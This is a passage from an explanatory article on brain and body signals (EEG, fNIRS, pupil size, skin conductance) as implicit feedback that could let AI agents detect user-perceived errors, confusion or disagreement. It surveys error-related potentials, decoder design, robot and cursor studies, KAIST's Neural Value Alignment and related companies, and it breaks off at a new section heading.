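# Brain and body signals as feedback for AI agents: detecting misunderstanding, lost attention and the wish to take back control

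## What is proposed, and what do the sensors measure?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal on a person's behalf, in software or through a robot. Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's sales spreadsheet while an accountant watches. It deletes forty rows that look like duplicates. The accountant sees almost at once that they are refunds, hesitates, checks a date, reaches for the keyboard and types "put those back". This takes seven or eight seconds, during which the agent recalculates the totals and starts a summary sheet from them.

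People supervise an agent by watching, approving, correcting and stopping its actions, and at present they do nearly all of this by keyboard, mouse or voice. Some researchers and companies want to add signals from the brain and body. Electrical activity on the scalp, blood oxygen in the brain, pupil width, pulse and sweat on the skin all vary with a person's mental state, and some of them change before the person says or does anything. If a computer could interpret those changes well enough, the agent might stop before taking an unwanted step, such as recalculating totals.

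Kyle Tsai presents the broadest version of the proposal in *Between The Matrix and Her* (2026). Tsai asks whether a system could recognise that it has misunderstood the user, or that the user has lost attention, feels that something is wrong or wants control back, before the user has to interrupt and say so. If the signals suggested any of these, the agent would ask a question, verify its last step, slow down or return control. In the spreadsheet case, it would pause after the deletion and ask whether the forty rows are duplicates.

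Tsai argues that a single yes-or-no signal can be more useful than a rich but unreliable one if it arrives at the right moment in work where mistakes have serious consequences. This is a much narrower goal than a machine that listens to an inner monologue. The text is an investor's essay that contains no experiment and ends with a view on where companies in the field might make money. Tsai states the idea clearly and is frank about the technical obstacles, but the evidence has to come from other sources.

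### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what a person deliberately tells a system, for example by typing a correction, giving a rating or pressing the stop button. Developers also rely on it to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. According to *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026), RLHF is still the main way of fitting large language models to human preferences.

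Explicit feedback takes effort, and it limits a user's reaction to the forms the interface accepts. *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) argues that users, from punch cards to touch screens, have had to translate their intentions into sequences of small explicit commands, and that this translation is a bottleneck.

Implicit feedback is information about a person's reaction that a system infers without the person deliberately giving it. Software already collects plenty of it without wearable sensors, such as when a user undoes an edit or abandons a task. But this behaviour is ambiguous, and doing nothing is the most ambiguous. An accountant who does nothing after the deletion may approve of it, may have missed it, may be confused by it, or may still be looking for the right key. Brain and body signals are interesting to the extent that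 they can tell these cases apart better than the clicks and pauses an agent can already observe.

### Active and passive brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into input for a computer. In the familiar, active kind, the user deliberately produces a pattern of brain activity as a command. *An open-source human-in-the-loop BCI research framework* (2023) gives the example of a person who deliberately thinks "left", "stop" or "forward", or who imagines moving a hand without moving it. In the reactive kind, the user still wants to convey something, but does so by attending to one of several stimuli that the computer presents. The computer works out which one from the brain's responses.

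*Towards passive brain–computer interfaces* (2011), by Thorsten Zander and Christian Kothe, adds a third category, the passive brain-computer interface, which uses "brain activity arising without the purpose of voluntary control". The accountant only reads the spreadsheet, and the system infers from the resulting brain activity whether they are overloaded, say, or have just seen something wrong.

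A passive interface takes none of the user's attention, so its low speed is easier to tolerate. The user can keep working, whereas someone spelling out a message letter by letter with an active interface has to wait through every delay. But users of a passive interface can't decline to send a signal, as they could decline to send a command with an active one. According to the German Research Foundation's report on *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, people cannot choose when to have an emotional state and cannot prevent a computer from detecting and using it. This lack of control is a large part of why consent is difficult for passive interfaces.

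### What each sensor measures

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. When large groups of neurons in the outer brain are active together, their electric fields add up to a few millionths of a volt at the scalp. EEG can time this activity precisely because the fields cross the skull and skin almost instantly, but it locates the activity poorly because tissue and bone weaken and smear the fields, and every electrode picks up a mixture. As Tsai points out, there is no unique way to calculate the activity of the neurons from scalp recordings, and a better neural network cannot recover information that the sensor never captured.

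Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) estimates changes in blood oxygen in the outer brain. Small lamps on the scalp shine near-infrared light into the head, and detectors a few centimetres away pick up the light that scatters back. Oxygen changes how strongly blood absorbs each wavelength, so the estimate can be made from the returning light. Active regions receive more oxygen-rich blood, but only after a few seconds.

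The remaining sensors measure the body rather than the brain. An eye tracker films the eyes, usually under infrared light, and computes where the person is looking and how wide the pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in the dark. *Bridging cognition and control through passive eye movement integration in motor imagery brain-computer interfaces* (2026) discusses whether such signals should be called "passive" and considers it too strict to reserve the word for involuntary reflexes, because most of the useful eye movements arise from the demands of the task. Heart rate and skin conductance are even less direct measures, because both follow the nervous system's general level of arousal, which rises after errors but also after good news, coffee or climbing stairs.

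| Sensor | What it physically measures | Typical delay after an event (approximate) | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage differences on the scalp | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds | Blinks, eye movements, muscle activity in the face and neck |
| fNIRS | Light absorption by blood in the outer brain | Starts after about 2 seconds, peaks at 5 to 6 | Blood flow in the scalp, head movement, hair |
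| Eye tracking and pupil size | Direction of gaze, diameter of the pupil | Gaze about 0.2 seconds; pupil 0.5 to 2 | Changes in light, blinks |
| Heart rate | Time between heartbeats | One to several seconds; measures of variability need a minute or so | Movement, posture, breathing |
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current passes through sweaty skin | Starts after 1 to 3 seconds, then peaks some seconds later | Temperature, movement, arousal from any other cause |

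In the spreadsheet example, these delays affect how early the agent can react. If the accountant notices the refunds at second zero and finishes typing at second seven, the EEG response is over within the first second, which leaves the agent at least six seconds before the typing ends. The blood-oxygen response peaks only when the accountant is already typing. For a sudden event like this one, EEG and eye measurements are the plausible early signals.

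A slow signal is less of a handicap when the state it measures lasts. The usual example is mental workload, the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. It depends on the person as much as on the task, since the same spreadsheet loads a trainee more heavily than an experienced accountant. Workload rises and falls over minutes, so a lag of five seconds does little harm. *Enhancing learning experiences* (2024) describes a system that estimated learners' cognitive load from EEG and adjusted the speed of the material as they worked. However, a high reading does not show why the workload is high. The accountant may be confused by the agent, or may be doing difficult work that is going well.

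### From recording to response

*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a brain-computer interface into five stages, from recording the signal to the device's response. The stages are meant mainly for commands, but a passive system goes through much the same steps.

First, an amplifier records the voltage at each electrode, typically a few hundred times a second. For an agent, the system must also log exactly when each action appeared on the screen. Without that log, nobody can match a brain response to the action that provoked it, and a response that lasts half a second is easy to attribute to the wrong action.

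The next step is to remove artefacts, which are signals in the recording that did not come from the brain. A blink, for example, produces a voltage many times larger than the response to an error. Filters remove slow drift and mains hum, and other algorithms try to separate out signals from the eyes and muscles. This is hard because artefacts may accompany the state being detected. A person who spots a mistake may frown, and a decoder could then learn to detect frowns. That might work well for the agent, but a cheap camera could do the same, and it would not be evidence that the decoder had decoded anything from the brain.

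The system then reduces the cleaned signal to a short list of numbers, called features. For a response to a single event, these might be the average voltages in successive 50-millisecond windows after the event. For a lasting state, they are more often the signal's strength in particular frequency bands. Chen and colleagues mention NeuroChat, an AI tutor that computes a learner's engagement from three such bands (alpha, beta and theta) and changes the difficulty of its explanations to match.

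A decoder is a trained classifier that turns the features into an estimate of the mental state. A simple one multiplies each feature by a weight and adds everything up. If *x* stands for the features, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, the estimated probability of the state is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

A large positive sum gives a probability near 1 and a large negative sum gives one near 0.

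In the last step, the agent responds. It receives, for example, a value of 0.7 for "the user has just perceived an error" and has to combine it with other information, such as what it did in that second, how easily it can undo the step, and whether the accountant's hand is moving towards the mouse. The value refers to a moment and doesn't identify what seemed wrong. If the agent had deleted rows and renamed a column in the same second, it could not tell from the reading alone which action the accountant had reacted to.

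Someone who controls a cursor with an active interface sees where it goes and gradually learns to produce clearer signals. The accountant, using a passive system, isn't trying to produce signals and has nothing to practise, so all of the learning has to happen in the decoder.

### Why a single reading is hard, and why decoders need labels

Much of what neuroscientists know about EEG responses comes from averages. An experimenter shows a participant many errors, cuts out the stretch of recording after each one and averages the stretches. Unrelated activity is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so it tends to cancel. The response to the error occurs every time, so it remains. With *N* repetitions, the noise shrinks by a factor of √*N*.

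The agent deletes the forty rows only once, so the system has one response to work with. Estimating a state from a single occurrence is called single-trial decoding, and a made-up example shows how much harder it is than using an average. Suppose that an error raises the voltage at one electrode by 5 microvolts on average, while unrelated activity makes single readings vary with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts. If errors and non-errors are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve, the best possible guess from one reading is right about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging 80 readings of the same kind, with independent noise, reduces the standard deviation to about 2.2 microvolts, and the best guess is then right about 87 per cent of the time.

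The brain response is the same in both cases. A laboratory could publish the average effect with complete statistical confidence, yet it would be close to useless to an agent that had only this one electrode. Real decoders combine many electrodes and many moments and score well above 55 per cent, but they do not eliminate the problem. Tsai makes the same complaint about demonstrations that reconstruct an image from 80 averaged trials, which show that the image leaves a trace in the brain but are no evidence of a responsive interface. Sometimes single-trial decoding fails. In her thesis on passive brain-computer interfaces, Lena Andreessen developed a test with morally unacceptable and morally neutral pictures, and found that current classifiers could not reliably tell from single trials how a participant had judged them.

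Engineers can't calculate in advance the pattern that "noticed an error" will make in a particular person's recording, so they fit the decoder's weights to labelled examples, which are stretches of recording for which they already have an answer. Calibration means recording such examples from a person to fit the decoder to that person. It takes time because anatomy and brain activity differ between people and because each person's signal drifts. Tsai thinks an hour of setup may be acceptable for an implant that restores someone's speech but would be unacceptable for ordinary software.

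Labels are easy to obtain for an active interface, because experimenters can ask a person to imagine moving their left hand a hundred times. People cannot be surprised by an error on request, so experimenters arrange situations in which the state ought to occur, such as errors planted at known times, or easy sums followed by hard ones. The label then records what the experimenter did, not what went on in the participant's head, so a participant who overlooks a planted error contributes a mislabelled example. A decoder that has learned to separate hard sums from easy ones also may not recognise high workload in someone who is checking an agent's spreadsheet. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* examines this question of transfer for conversation, using classifiers that researchers first developed in controlled tasks.

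### Who is pursuing the idea

The largest project aimed specifically at reading reactions is "Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems" (NAFAS). Germany's federal cybersecurity innovation agency, the Cyberagentur, commissioned it from Zander Labs, a company that Thorsten Zander co-founded. According to Cyberagentur's *Secure Society*, the project has a budget of 29.85 million euros over 48 months and is meant to produce four demonstrators for safety-critical applications. Its long-term aim is autonomous systems that adapt to a person's state without active input. Lukas Gehrke's slides for Games for Health Europe (2026) list workload, focus, flow and error among the project's components. Gehrke also acknowledges that such systems have historically stayed in laboratories because the hardware is fragile and the signals are poor outside controlled conditions. The project should end in November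 2027, according to Fraunhofer IDMT's *Mobile EEG for neuroadaptive systems* (2026), where Zander Labs describes cognitive states as a new kind of training data for AI.

Zander goes further in an interview for the Foresight Institute's podcast, *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*. He presents passive interfaces as perhaps the most concrete path to solving AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. His company depends on this technology, and his claim goes far beyond the evidence from four demonstrators.

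Academic groups are working on smaller parts of this idea. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes using fNIRS recordings from people watching agents to guide the agents' training. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses EEG to steer a language model's output towards a user's unstated preferences.

Merge Labs, a brain-interface laboratory, has raised far more money, though its plans are vaguer. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (15 January 2026) that it was joining the laboratory's first funding round. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs with others in a personal capacity. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* (2026) that the round raised 252 million dollars. OpenAI has not disclosed its share. Merge Labs is developing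 devices that use ultrasound instead of electrodes.

The statement about the investment describes more direct ways to "express intent", which suggests commands, and AI that can interpret intent from limited and noisy signals, which could mean either commands or reactions. It does not mention errors, confusion or lapses of attention, so it doesn't show that the investment is meant to produce agents that sense their users' doubts. Merge had still not said publicly in October 2026 which applications it plans, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The article is mainly about a rival, Bridge Neurotech, which wants to build a wearable ultrasound device that measures how fast blood moves through the brain. Blood flow follows neural activity with a lag of seconds, so such a device should be better for measuring workload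 than for detecting a user's reaction at the moment they see forty refunds disappear.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, works on detecting deliberate commands. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, moves a cursor by thought, as Ashlee Vance recounts in *The Merge*. With a newer prototype, a participant in its speech study can start an AI agent, Musk's Grok, by thinking of saying "Hey Neuralink" along with a task, as NTN24 reported in *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026). This is explicit feedback, since the person decides to speak to the agent, though it comes through an unusual channel. Success at this shows that electrodes inside the skull can pick up an intended command, but not whether a cap on the outside can pick up a reaction that its wearer never meant to send.

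## Can brain signals show that a person has noticed an agent's error?

Of the reactions an agent could use as feedback, noticing an error has the best-studied brain signal. Researchers have recorded it since the early 1990s, and engineers have used it to correct cursors and robots. In the spreadsheet example, the accountant sees forty refunds disappear, and within about half a second the EEG changes in a way that a computer can sometimes recognise.

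### The error-related potential

An error-related potential is a brief EEG response that occurs when a person perceives an error, whether their own or someone else's. Neuroscientists first found it in people doing simple tasks quickly. In one common task, five arrows appear in a row and the participant presses a left or right key to match the middle one. When the outer arrows point the other way, people often press the wrong key and realize it immediately.

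After a slip like this, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dips, reaching its lowest point within about 100 milliseconds of the key press. This dip, called the error-related negativity, comes too early to be a reaction to anything on the screen. It probably arises because the brain compares the movement it has just ordered with the one the arrows called for. Most estimates place the source in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the medial frontal cortex next to it.

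A slower positive wave, the error positivity, follows between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the key press and is strongest further back on the head. It is more closely linked to awareness than the early negativity. When experimenters ask people to report their own mistakes, the error positivity is larger after the mistakes they report than after the ones they miss. The early negativity often appears after both kinds, and researchers still disagree about how much awareness changes it. An agent should therefore give more weight to the later wave when estimating whether its user has consciously noticed something, even though this means waiting a few hundred milliseconds longer.

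### When the machine makes the mistake

The accountant watching the agent delete rows has pressed no key, so they have no movement of their own to compare with anything. They have to see the change and work out what it means. Both the negativity and the positivity still appear when people watch someone else make an error, but they come later, as Perez-Osorio notes in *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams*. In experiments where a cursor or a robot visibly moves the wrong way, a negative peak typically arrives about 250 milliseconds after the movement and a positive peak between 300 and 400, often followed by a slower negative wave. These times apply to events that a person understands at a glance. Understanding that forty rows are missing takes longer, and the extra time will vary from one deletion to the next.

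The brain's response to an error also seems to depend on who the partner is. *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* describes people working with a human or a robot on a task in real time. Around 200 to 300 milliseconds after something disturbed the participant's action, the brain response differed according to the type of partner. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, brain scans could distinguish a human partner's errors from an artificial partner's, but only when the participant and the partner shared a goal. Participants behaved much the same after the errors in either case. Engineers who want to read reactions to an agent should therefore calibrate the decoder on an agent's errors, in work whose outcome the person cares about. Recordings of people watching other people may not be good enough.

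The response may reflect surprise rather than the error itself, because rare events that are correct can also produce a negativity over the front of the head. Errors are rarer than correct actions in most experiments, so a decoder may learn to detect surprise. For a robot that sorts objects, surprises and errors are nearly the same. But a software agent sometimes surprises its user by finding a better way to do the job, and it should not stop and apologise when that happens.

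Reacting to disagreement is also different from noticing an error. In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, a study of people paired with an AI, the AI's feedback agreed with participants' answers on 75 per cent of trials and disagreed at random on the rest. Reviewers pointed out in their published reviews that the participants' own accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who are guessing can't recognise a mistake, so their brain responses may show how they react to being contradicted. Similarly, an accountant who doesn't know whether the forty rows are duplicates can't recognise an agent's mistake about them.

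### How a decoder turns the response into a probability

Suppose the accountant wears a cap with 32 electrodes and the agent has logged when each of its actions appeared on the screen. The design below is common and uses typical values.

The software extracts the EEG from 200 milliseconds before an action to 800 milliseconds after it. At 250 measurements a second, this gives 250 values for each electrode and 8,000 in total. A filter, which usually runs continuously before this extraction, keeps only the slow waves, roughly between 0.5 and 15 cycles a second, because the peaks of the response each last around 100 milliseconds. This removes mains hum and much of the muscle noise. Results from recordings tend to look better than results from live use, partly because a filter applied to a finished recording can also use later measurements, while a live system can use only those it already has.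 The software then subtracts the average voltage of the 200 milliseconds before the action, so that slow drift isn't mistaken for a response.

Next it averages the voltage at each electrode over ten 50-millisecond windows, from 100 to 600 milliseconds after the action. With 32 electrodes, this reduces the response to 320 numbers.

Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, then decides how much weight each number deserves. It uses labelled examples to work out the average pattern after errors, *μ*₁, the average pattern after correct actions, *μ*₀, and a table Σ of how the noise in each number varies with the noise in every other. The weights are

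*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

and the constant is

*b* = −½ *w*·(*μ*₁ + *μ*₀) + ln(*π*₁/*π*₀),

where *π*₁ and *π*₀ are the shares of errors and correct actions that the designer expects. The formula given earlier for *p* then turns a new reading into the probability of an error.

A made-up case with two windows shows why the method needs the table of noise. Suppose the early and late windows average −3 and 6 microvolts after errors, and 0 and 2 microvolts after correct actions. The noise in each window has a standard deviation of 8 microvolts. If the noise in the two windows is unrelated, the best decoder is right about 62 per cent of the time. If the noise is correlated at 0.5, because a slow drift pushes both windows up or down together, accuracy rises to about 67 per cent. The decoder's weights for the two windows have opposite signs, so much of the shared drift cancels.

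With correlated noise, a reading of −6 microvolts in the early window and 9 in the late one gives a 74 per cent probability that the action was an error, if errors and correct actions are equally common. If the designer expects only one action in twenty to be an error, the same reading gives 13 per cent. A decoder's output therefore means little unless the designer also states what share of actions it assumes to be errors.

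For 320 numbers, the table has 51,360 separate entries, but a calibration session may provide only a few hundred examples. With so few examples, the estimated entries are mostly noise. Engineers reduce this problem with shrinkage, which moves the table towards a simpler one in which the numbers are unrelated. They then test the decoder on recordings that weren't used to fit it, because 320 weights can fit a few hundred examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones.

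The calculation takes a few milliseconds after the last window ends, so an agent could have its estimate a little over 0.6 seconds after the action appears, if the accountant understands the action immediately.

### The cursor that followed its audience

A decoder that is often wrong can still be useful if it gets many chances. Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control*, showed this with a cursor that jumped from point to point on a grid. Participants watched the cursor and knew which point was the target. They gave no commands and did not know that their brain activity influenced where the cursor went.

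At first the cursor moved in random directions. After each jump, the decoder estimated from the EEG whether the movement had matched the participant's expectations. Jumps towards the target produced different responses from jumps away from it, and the more a jump violated expectations, the larger the response. The computer updated its estimate of which directions the participant favoured after every jump and made those directions more likely. The cursor began to head for the target and reached it in fewer moves than random movement would have needed.

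Zander and colleagues traced the response to the medial prefrontal cortex. This check mattered because participants' eyes follow a moving cursor, and eye movements leave large traces in EEG that a decoder could have used to identify the cursor's direction.

Suppose a decoder judges each jump correctly 70 per cent of the time. A single reading is then unreliable, but a majority vote over five independent readings is right about 84 per cent of the time. The cursor can collect those readings because a wrong jump does no harm and another jump soon follows. An agent that deletes rows from the accounts can't reasonably do the same, because repeating a wrong deletion would cause more damage.

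Each jump was what the paper calls a probe, an event the computer caused partly to observe the person's reaction. A spreadsheet agent could do something similar without harm by showing a proposed deletion before carrying it out. The EEG would then help the agent choose between proposals, although it could also ask the user directly at that point.

### The robot that changed its mind

In *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) extended the idea from on-screen tasks to a physical robot. A person wearing an EEG cap watched Baxter, a two-armed humanoid robot, choose one of two objects. If the decoder detected an error-related potential as Baxter made its choice, the robot switched to the other object.

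The participants came from the general population, and the researchers neither trained nor screened them. They only had to watch the robot and judge its actions, which was more convenient than earlier methods of controlling robots by EEG. According to MIT News, those methods had required people to learn to "think" in a prescribed way.

The decoder's own mistakes also produced useful signals. If the decoder missed the response to a wrong choice, Baxter carried on towards the wrong object, and if it raised a false alarm, Baxter abandoned the right one. In both cases the person saw a second error, which produced another error-related potential. Classification improved greatly when Salazar-Gomez and colleagues included this secondary response in their analysis of the recordings, but the live system could not yet use it. MIT News reported that Stephanie Gil, one of the researchers, expected accuracy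 of more than 90 per cent once it could.

The system succeeds largely because there are only two objects, so a signal that one choice was wrong also identifies the right one. When the accountant reacts to the deleted rows, however, the agent might need to restore all forty, restore only some of them, change its rule for finding duplicates, or stop touching that sheet. An error-related potential can prompt the agent to reconsider, but it doesn't show which of these corrections is needed.

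Later researchers have mostly kept to the same arrangement. According to *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots*, work on training robots from brain activity has focused on reward and error signals, typically from a person watching the robot. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), for example, uses such signals to help a robot learn to manipulate objects.

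### Neural Value Alignment: wrong goal or wrong method?

The newest system, Neural Value Alignment, is meant to detect more than whether something went wrong. A team under Sang Wan Lee developed it with Microsoft Research Asia, and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) announced it on 11 September 2026. The paper, *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*, with Xin Xu as first author, appeared online in August in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*.

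The researchers start from a problem they call goal-action ambiguity. A person who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to someone else, and a thirsty person may reach for the cup, pick up a bottle or ask somebody for a drink. An agent that watches only behaviour can therefore be wrong about either the goal or the action.

Their proposed solution uses two quantities from the theory of learning. A reward prediction error is the difference between the value of what a person gets and the value they expected. A state prediction error measures how unexpected the latest event was, whether or not it was welcome. It is often defined as 1 minus the probability the person had given that event. The KAIST researchers associate the reward prediction error with an agent that has misunderstood the goal, and the state prediction error with an agent that pursues the right goal in an unexpected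 way.

New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (2026) illustrates this with a household robot whose user wants water but asks only for something to drink. If the robot brings coffee, its goal is wrong. If it fills a glass from the kitchen tap instead of using the bottle beside the user, its goal is right but its method is unexpected. The article also describes two other cases.

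| What the robot does | Goal | Method | Error in KAIST's scheme | What the robot should reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the bottle of water beside the user | Right | Expected | None | Nothing |
| Fills a glass from the kitchen tap | Right | Unexpected | State prediction error | How it gets the water |
| Hands over a flask of coffee beside the user | Wrong | Expected | Reward prediction error | What the user wants |
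| Goes to the kitchen and makes coffee | Wrong | Unexpected | Both | What the user wants, and how to get it |

Suppose that water is worth 1 to the user and coffee 0.2, and that the user is 90 per cent sure of getting water. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If coffee arrives, the reward prediction error is 0.2 − 0.92 = −0.72, a clear disappointment. If water from the tap arrives, the error is only 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. But if the user had thought it only 10 per cent likely that the robot would go to the kitchen, the state prediction error is 0.9 when it sets off in that direction.

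A decoder that could reliably separate these would be much more useful than one that only detects an error. The accountant's agent could use this to decide whether to try another way of finding duplicates or ask whether the accountant wanted them removed at all.

#### What the team recorded and what it simulated

The KAIST team recorded EEG from people as they watched an AI perform tasks. The EEG patterns differed between when the AI had the wrong goal and when it used an unexpected method, and a third pattern appeared when both happened at once. The researchers then trained a deep-learning decoder to identify from the EEG how a person was interpreting the AI's behaviour.

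An algorithm feeds the decoder's output back to the agent. When the decoder detects a state prediction error, the agent keeps its estimate of the goal and changes its course of action. When it detects a reward prediction error, the agent searches again for what the person wants.

The team tested this algorithm's benefit in simulation, where the agent adapted faster than existing methods when a person's goal suddenly changed and when some of the neural feedback was missing. An agent that used both kinds of error adapted faster than one that used either kind alone or relied on behaviour alone. The recordings came from real people, but the evidence for faster adaptation comes from a computer model. New Atlas makes the same point, and adds that no freely moving robot has yet used someone's EEG to correct itself around the house. Descriptions of the system as correcting AI "in real time" go beyond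 this evidence.

Neither KAIST's announcement nor the New Atlas article gives the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy. A decoder choosing between no error, a wrong goal, a wrong method and both errors would be right 25 per cent of the time by guessing, if the four were equally common. An accuracy of 50 per cent would be scientifically interesting but would still leave the agent misinformed half the time. The simulation's result also depends on how often the simulated feedback was wrong. Missing feedback is a fairly mild test, because an agent that receives none can carry on as before, whereas wrong feedback may make it look for a new goal when it already had the right one.

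#### Can EEG separate the two errors?

It is also uncertain what the decoder distinguishes. In the example above, the user thought coffee only 10 per cent likely, so its arrival is both a disappointment and, by the formula, a state prediction error of 0.9. Wrong goals are usually surprising as well as disappointing, so it is hard to design an experiment that produces one kind of error without the other.

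In *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) studied this kind of overlap. Participants judged a time interval and then learned whether they had won or lost. The researchers varied whether the outcome was good or bad, how large it was and how likely it was, and used each participant's behaviour to calculate what that person should have expected. They then looked for each quantity in the EEG, trial by trial.

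When Hoy and colleagues analysed good and bad outcomes separately, they found two different responses in an early part of the brain response, one to losses and one to wins. Each grew with the size of the surprise, and their overlap had made it look as if a single signal showed whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. A later positive wave at the front of the head varied with how probable the outcome had been.

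This does not refute KAIST's result. Hoy and colleagues separated several kinds of prediction error, which is encouraging, and a deep network may find differences their method would miss. But such a network will use any difference between the experimental conditions, including how large the surprise was or what the participant was looking at. To show that a decoder detects a wrong goal, researchers would need wrong goals and wrong methods that are equally surprising and look equally different on the screen, and they would need to test the decoder on a new task.

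The boundary between goal and method also depends on the person. Someone who can't stand tap water wanted bottled water, so for them the trip to the kitchen is a mistake about the goal. The accountant's case is also unclear. The agent correctly understood that it should remove duplicates and chose a bad way to identify them, but the accountant has just seen forty refunds disappear and may well feel that the outcome itself is wrong.

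### When did the error happen?

The decoders described so far depend on knowing when a possible error occurs. The cursor jumps and Baxter makes its choice at known instants, so the software can cut out the EEG around each one and compare segments aligned to the same kind of event. An AI agent's mistakes seldom have such a clear time. A mistake may be in the middle of a paragraph that the user reads at their own pace, or it may be a poor plan whose consequences become obvious over ten minutes, with no single moment at which the user becomes alarmed.

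Even small differences in timing interfere with decoding. If a response arrives 150 milliseconds later than usual, it falls three windows later, where the decoder's weights are meant for another part of the wave. Variation in timing also flattens the average response. For example, suppose a peak is shaped like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. If the moment of noticing varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the peak in the average shrinks to about a fifth of its height, leaving the researcher with hardly any pattern to calibrate with.

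One answer is to run the decoder many times a second, each time on the last second of EEG, but this creates many chances for a false alarm. At ten readings a second, a ten-minute task produces 6,000 readings. If 1 per cent of them wrongly indicate an error, there will be 60 false alarms. Designers can require several positive readings in a row before the agent reacts, which removes many false alarms but also some real detections.

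In a hypothetical example, a person steers a robotic arm by moving their own hand, and in some trials the arm unexpectedly stops following the hand. A decoder that runs continuously detects the person's brain response in 70 per cent of the trials with a fault, but gives a false alarm in 13 per cent of the trials without one, or about one in eight.

That rate of false alarms might be tolerable in a laboratory but would be tiresome in an office. If each stretch of faultless work lasted five seconds, there would be a false alarm about every 40 seconds. The fault in this example is also easy to notice, because the arm suddenly stops following the person's hand. People take in a misleading sentence far more gradually.

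Eye tracking can supply some of the missing timing. When the user's gaze lands on a word or a cell, the software can treat that moment as the event and extract the EEG recorded around it. This helps with reading, but the eyes move about every quarter of a second, so the brain's responses to successive words overlap and the software has to separate them statistically. Eye tracking doesn't help if the accountant looks at the new total, feels uneasy and realises what is missing only three cells later.

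An agent could also create clear moments itself by revealing one finished step at a time instead of streaming its work, or by showing a short message such as "Deleted 40 rows". The decoder would then have an exact time to work from, as it did with the cursor and the robot. But the accountant would be reacting to the message, not to the work behind it. "Removed 40 duplicates" would look the same even if some of the rows weren't duplicates, so an accountant who read only that would have no reason to produce an error response.

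## Can the signals reveal confusion or disagreement in conversation with an AI?

Much of an agent's output is language, such as answers, explanations and summaries of its work. A person's reaction to a paragraph is harder to interpret than their reaction to a cursor that moves the wrong way, partly because "misunderstanding" covers several different problems.

Suppose the accountant asks, "Which of these rows are duplicates?" and the agent replies with a paragraph. The accountant may not follow it, may follow it but stumble over an unexpected word, or may understand it all and think the agent is wrong. Or the reply may be clear and true but answer a different question, such as how spreadsheet software finds duplicates in general. Each case calls for a different response. A simpler explanation helps someone who is lost, but it irritates someone who understood the first one and disagrees with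 it.

| Problem | Signal that researchers have linked to it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't follow the output | More theta activity at the front of the head and less alpha further back; longer or repeated looks at the text | Any demanding task can produce these changes |
| The user finds a word unexpected | The N400, a brief EEG response | True statements can be unexpected too |
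| The user disagrees with the content | N400 and later positive waves, in averaged recordings | Decoders perform at chance on single reactions |
| The user sees that the AI has misread the request | None of its own; the error-related potential is the nearest candidate | Often no single word reveals the misreading |

### The N400 and unexpected words

The N400 is a negative wave in the EEG that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is strongest over the middle and back of the head. It grows when a word fits its context poorly. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which people read sentences that described Dutch trains as yellow, white or sour. The trains are yellow, so "white" is false, while "sour" makes no sense. Both words produced a larger N400 than "yellow", so the response depends on what readers know about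 the world as well as on what words mean.

Researchers often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the word's probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 per cent has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Words with higher surprisal tend to produce a larger N400.

This limits the N400's value as feedback, because a language model calculates such probabilities as it writes, so the agent already has an estimate of how surprising each word will be. EEG adds information only where a particular reader's expectations differ from the model's. An accountant who knows that the company has no Norwegian customers will be surprised by "Norway" in a list of refunds, while the model may have given the word a fairly high probability. But the N400 doesn't show that the word is wrong, because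 the company may have gained a Norwegian customer last week.

### Noticing that an AI's statement is false

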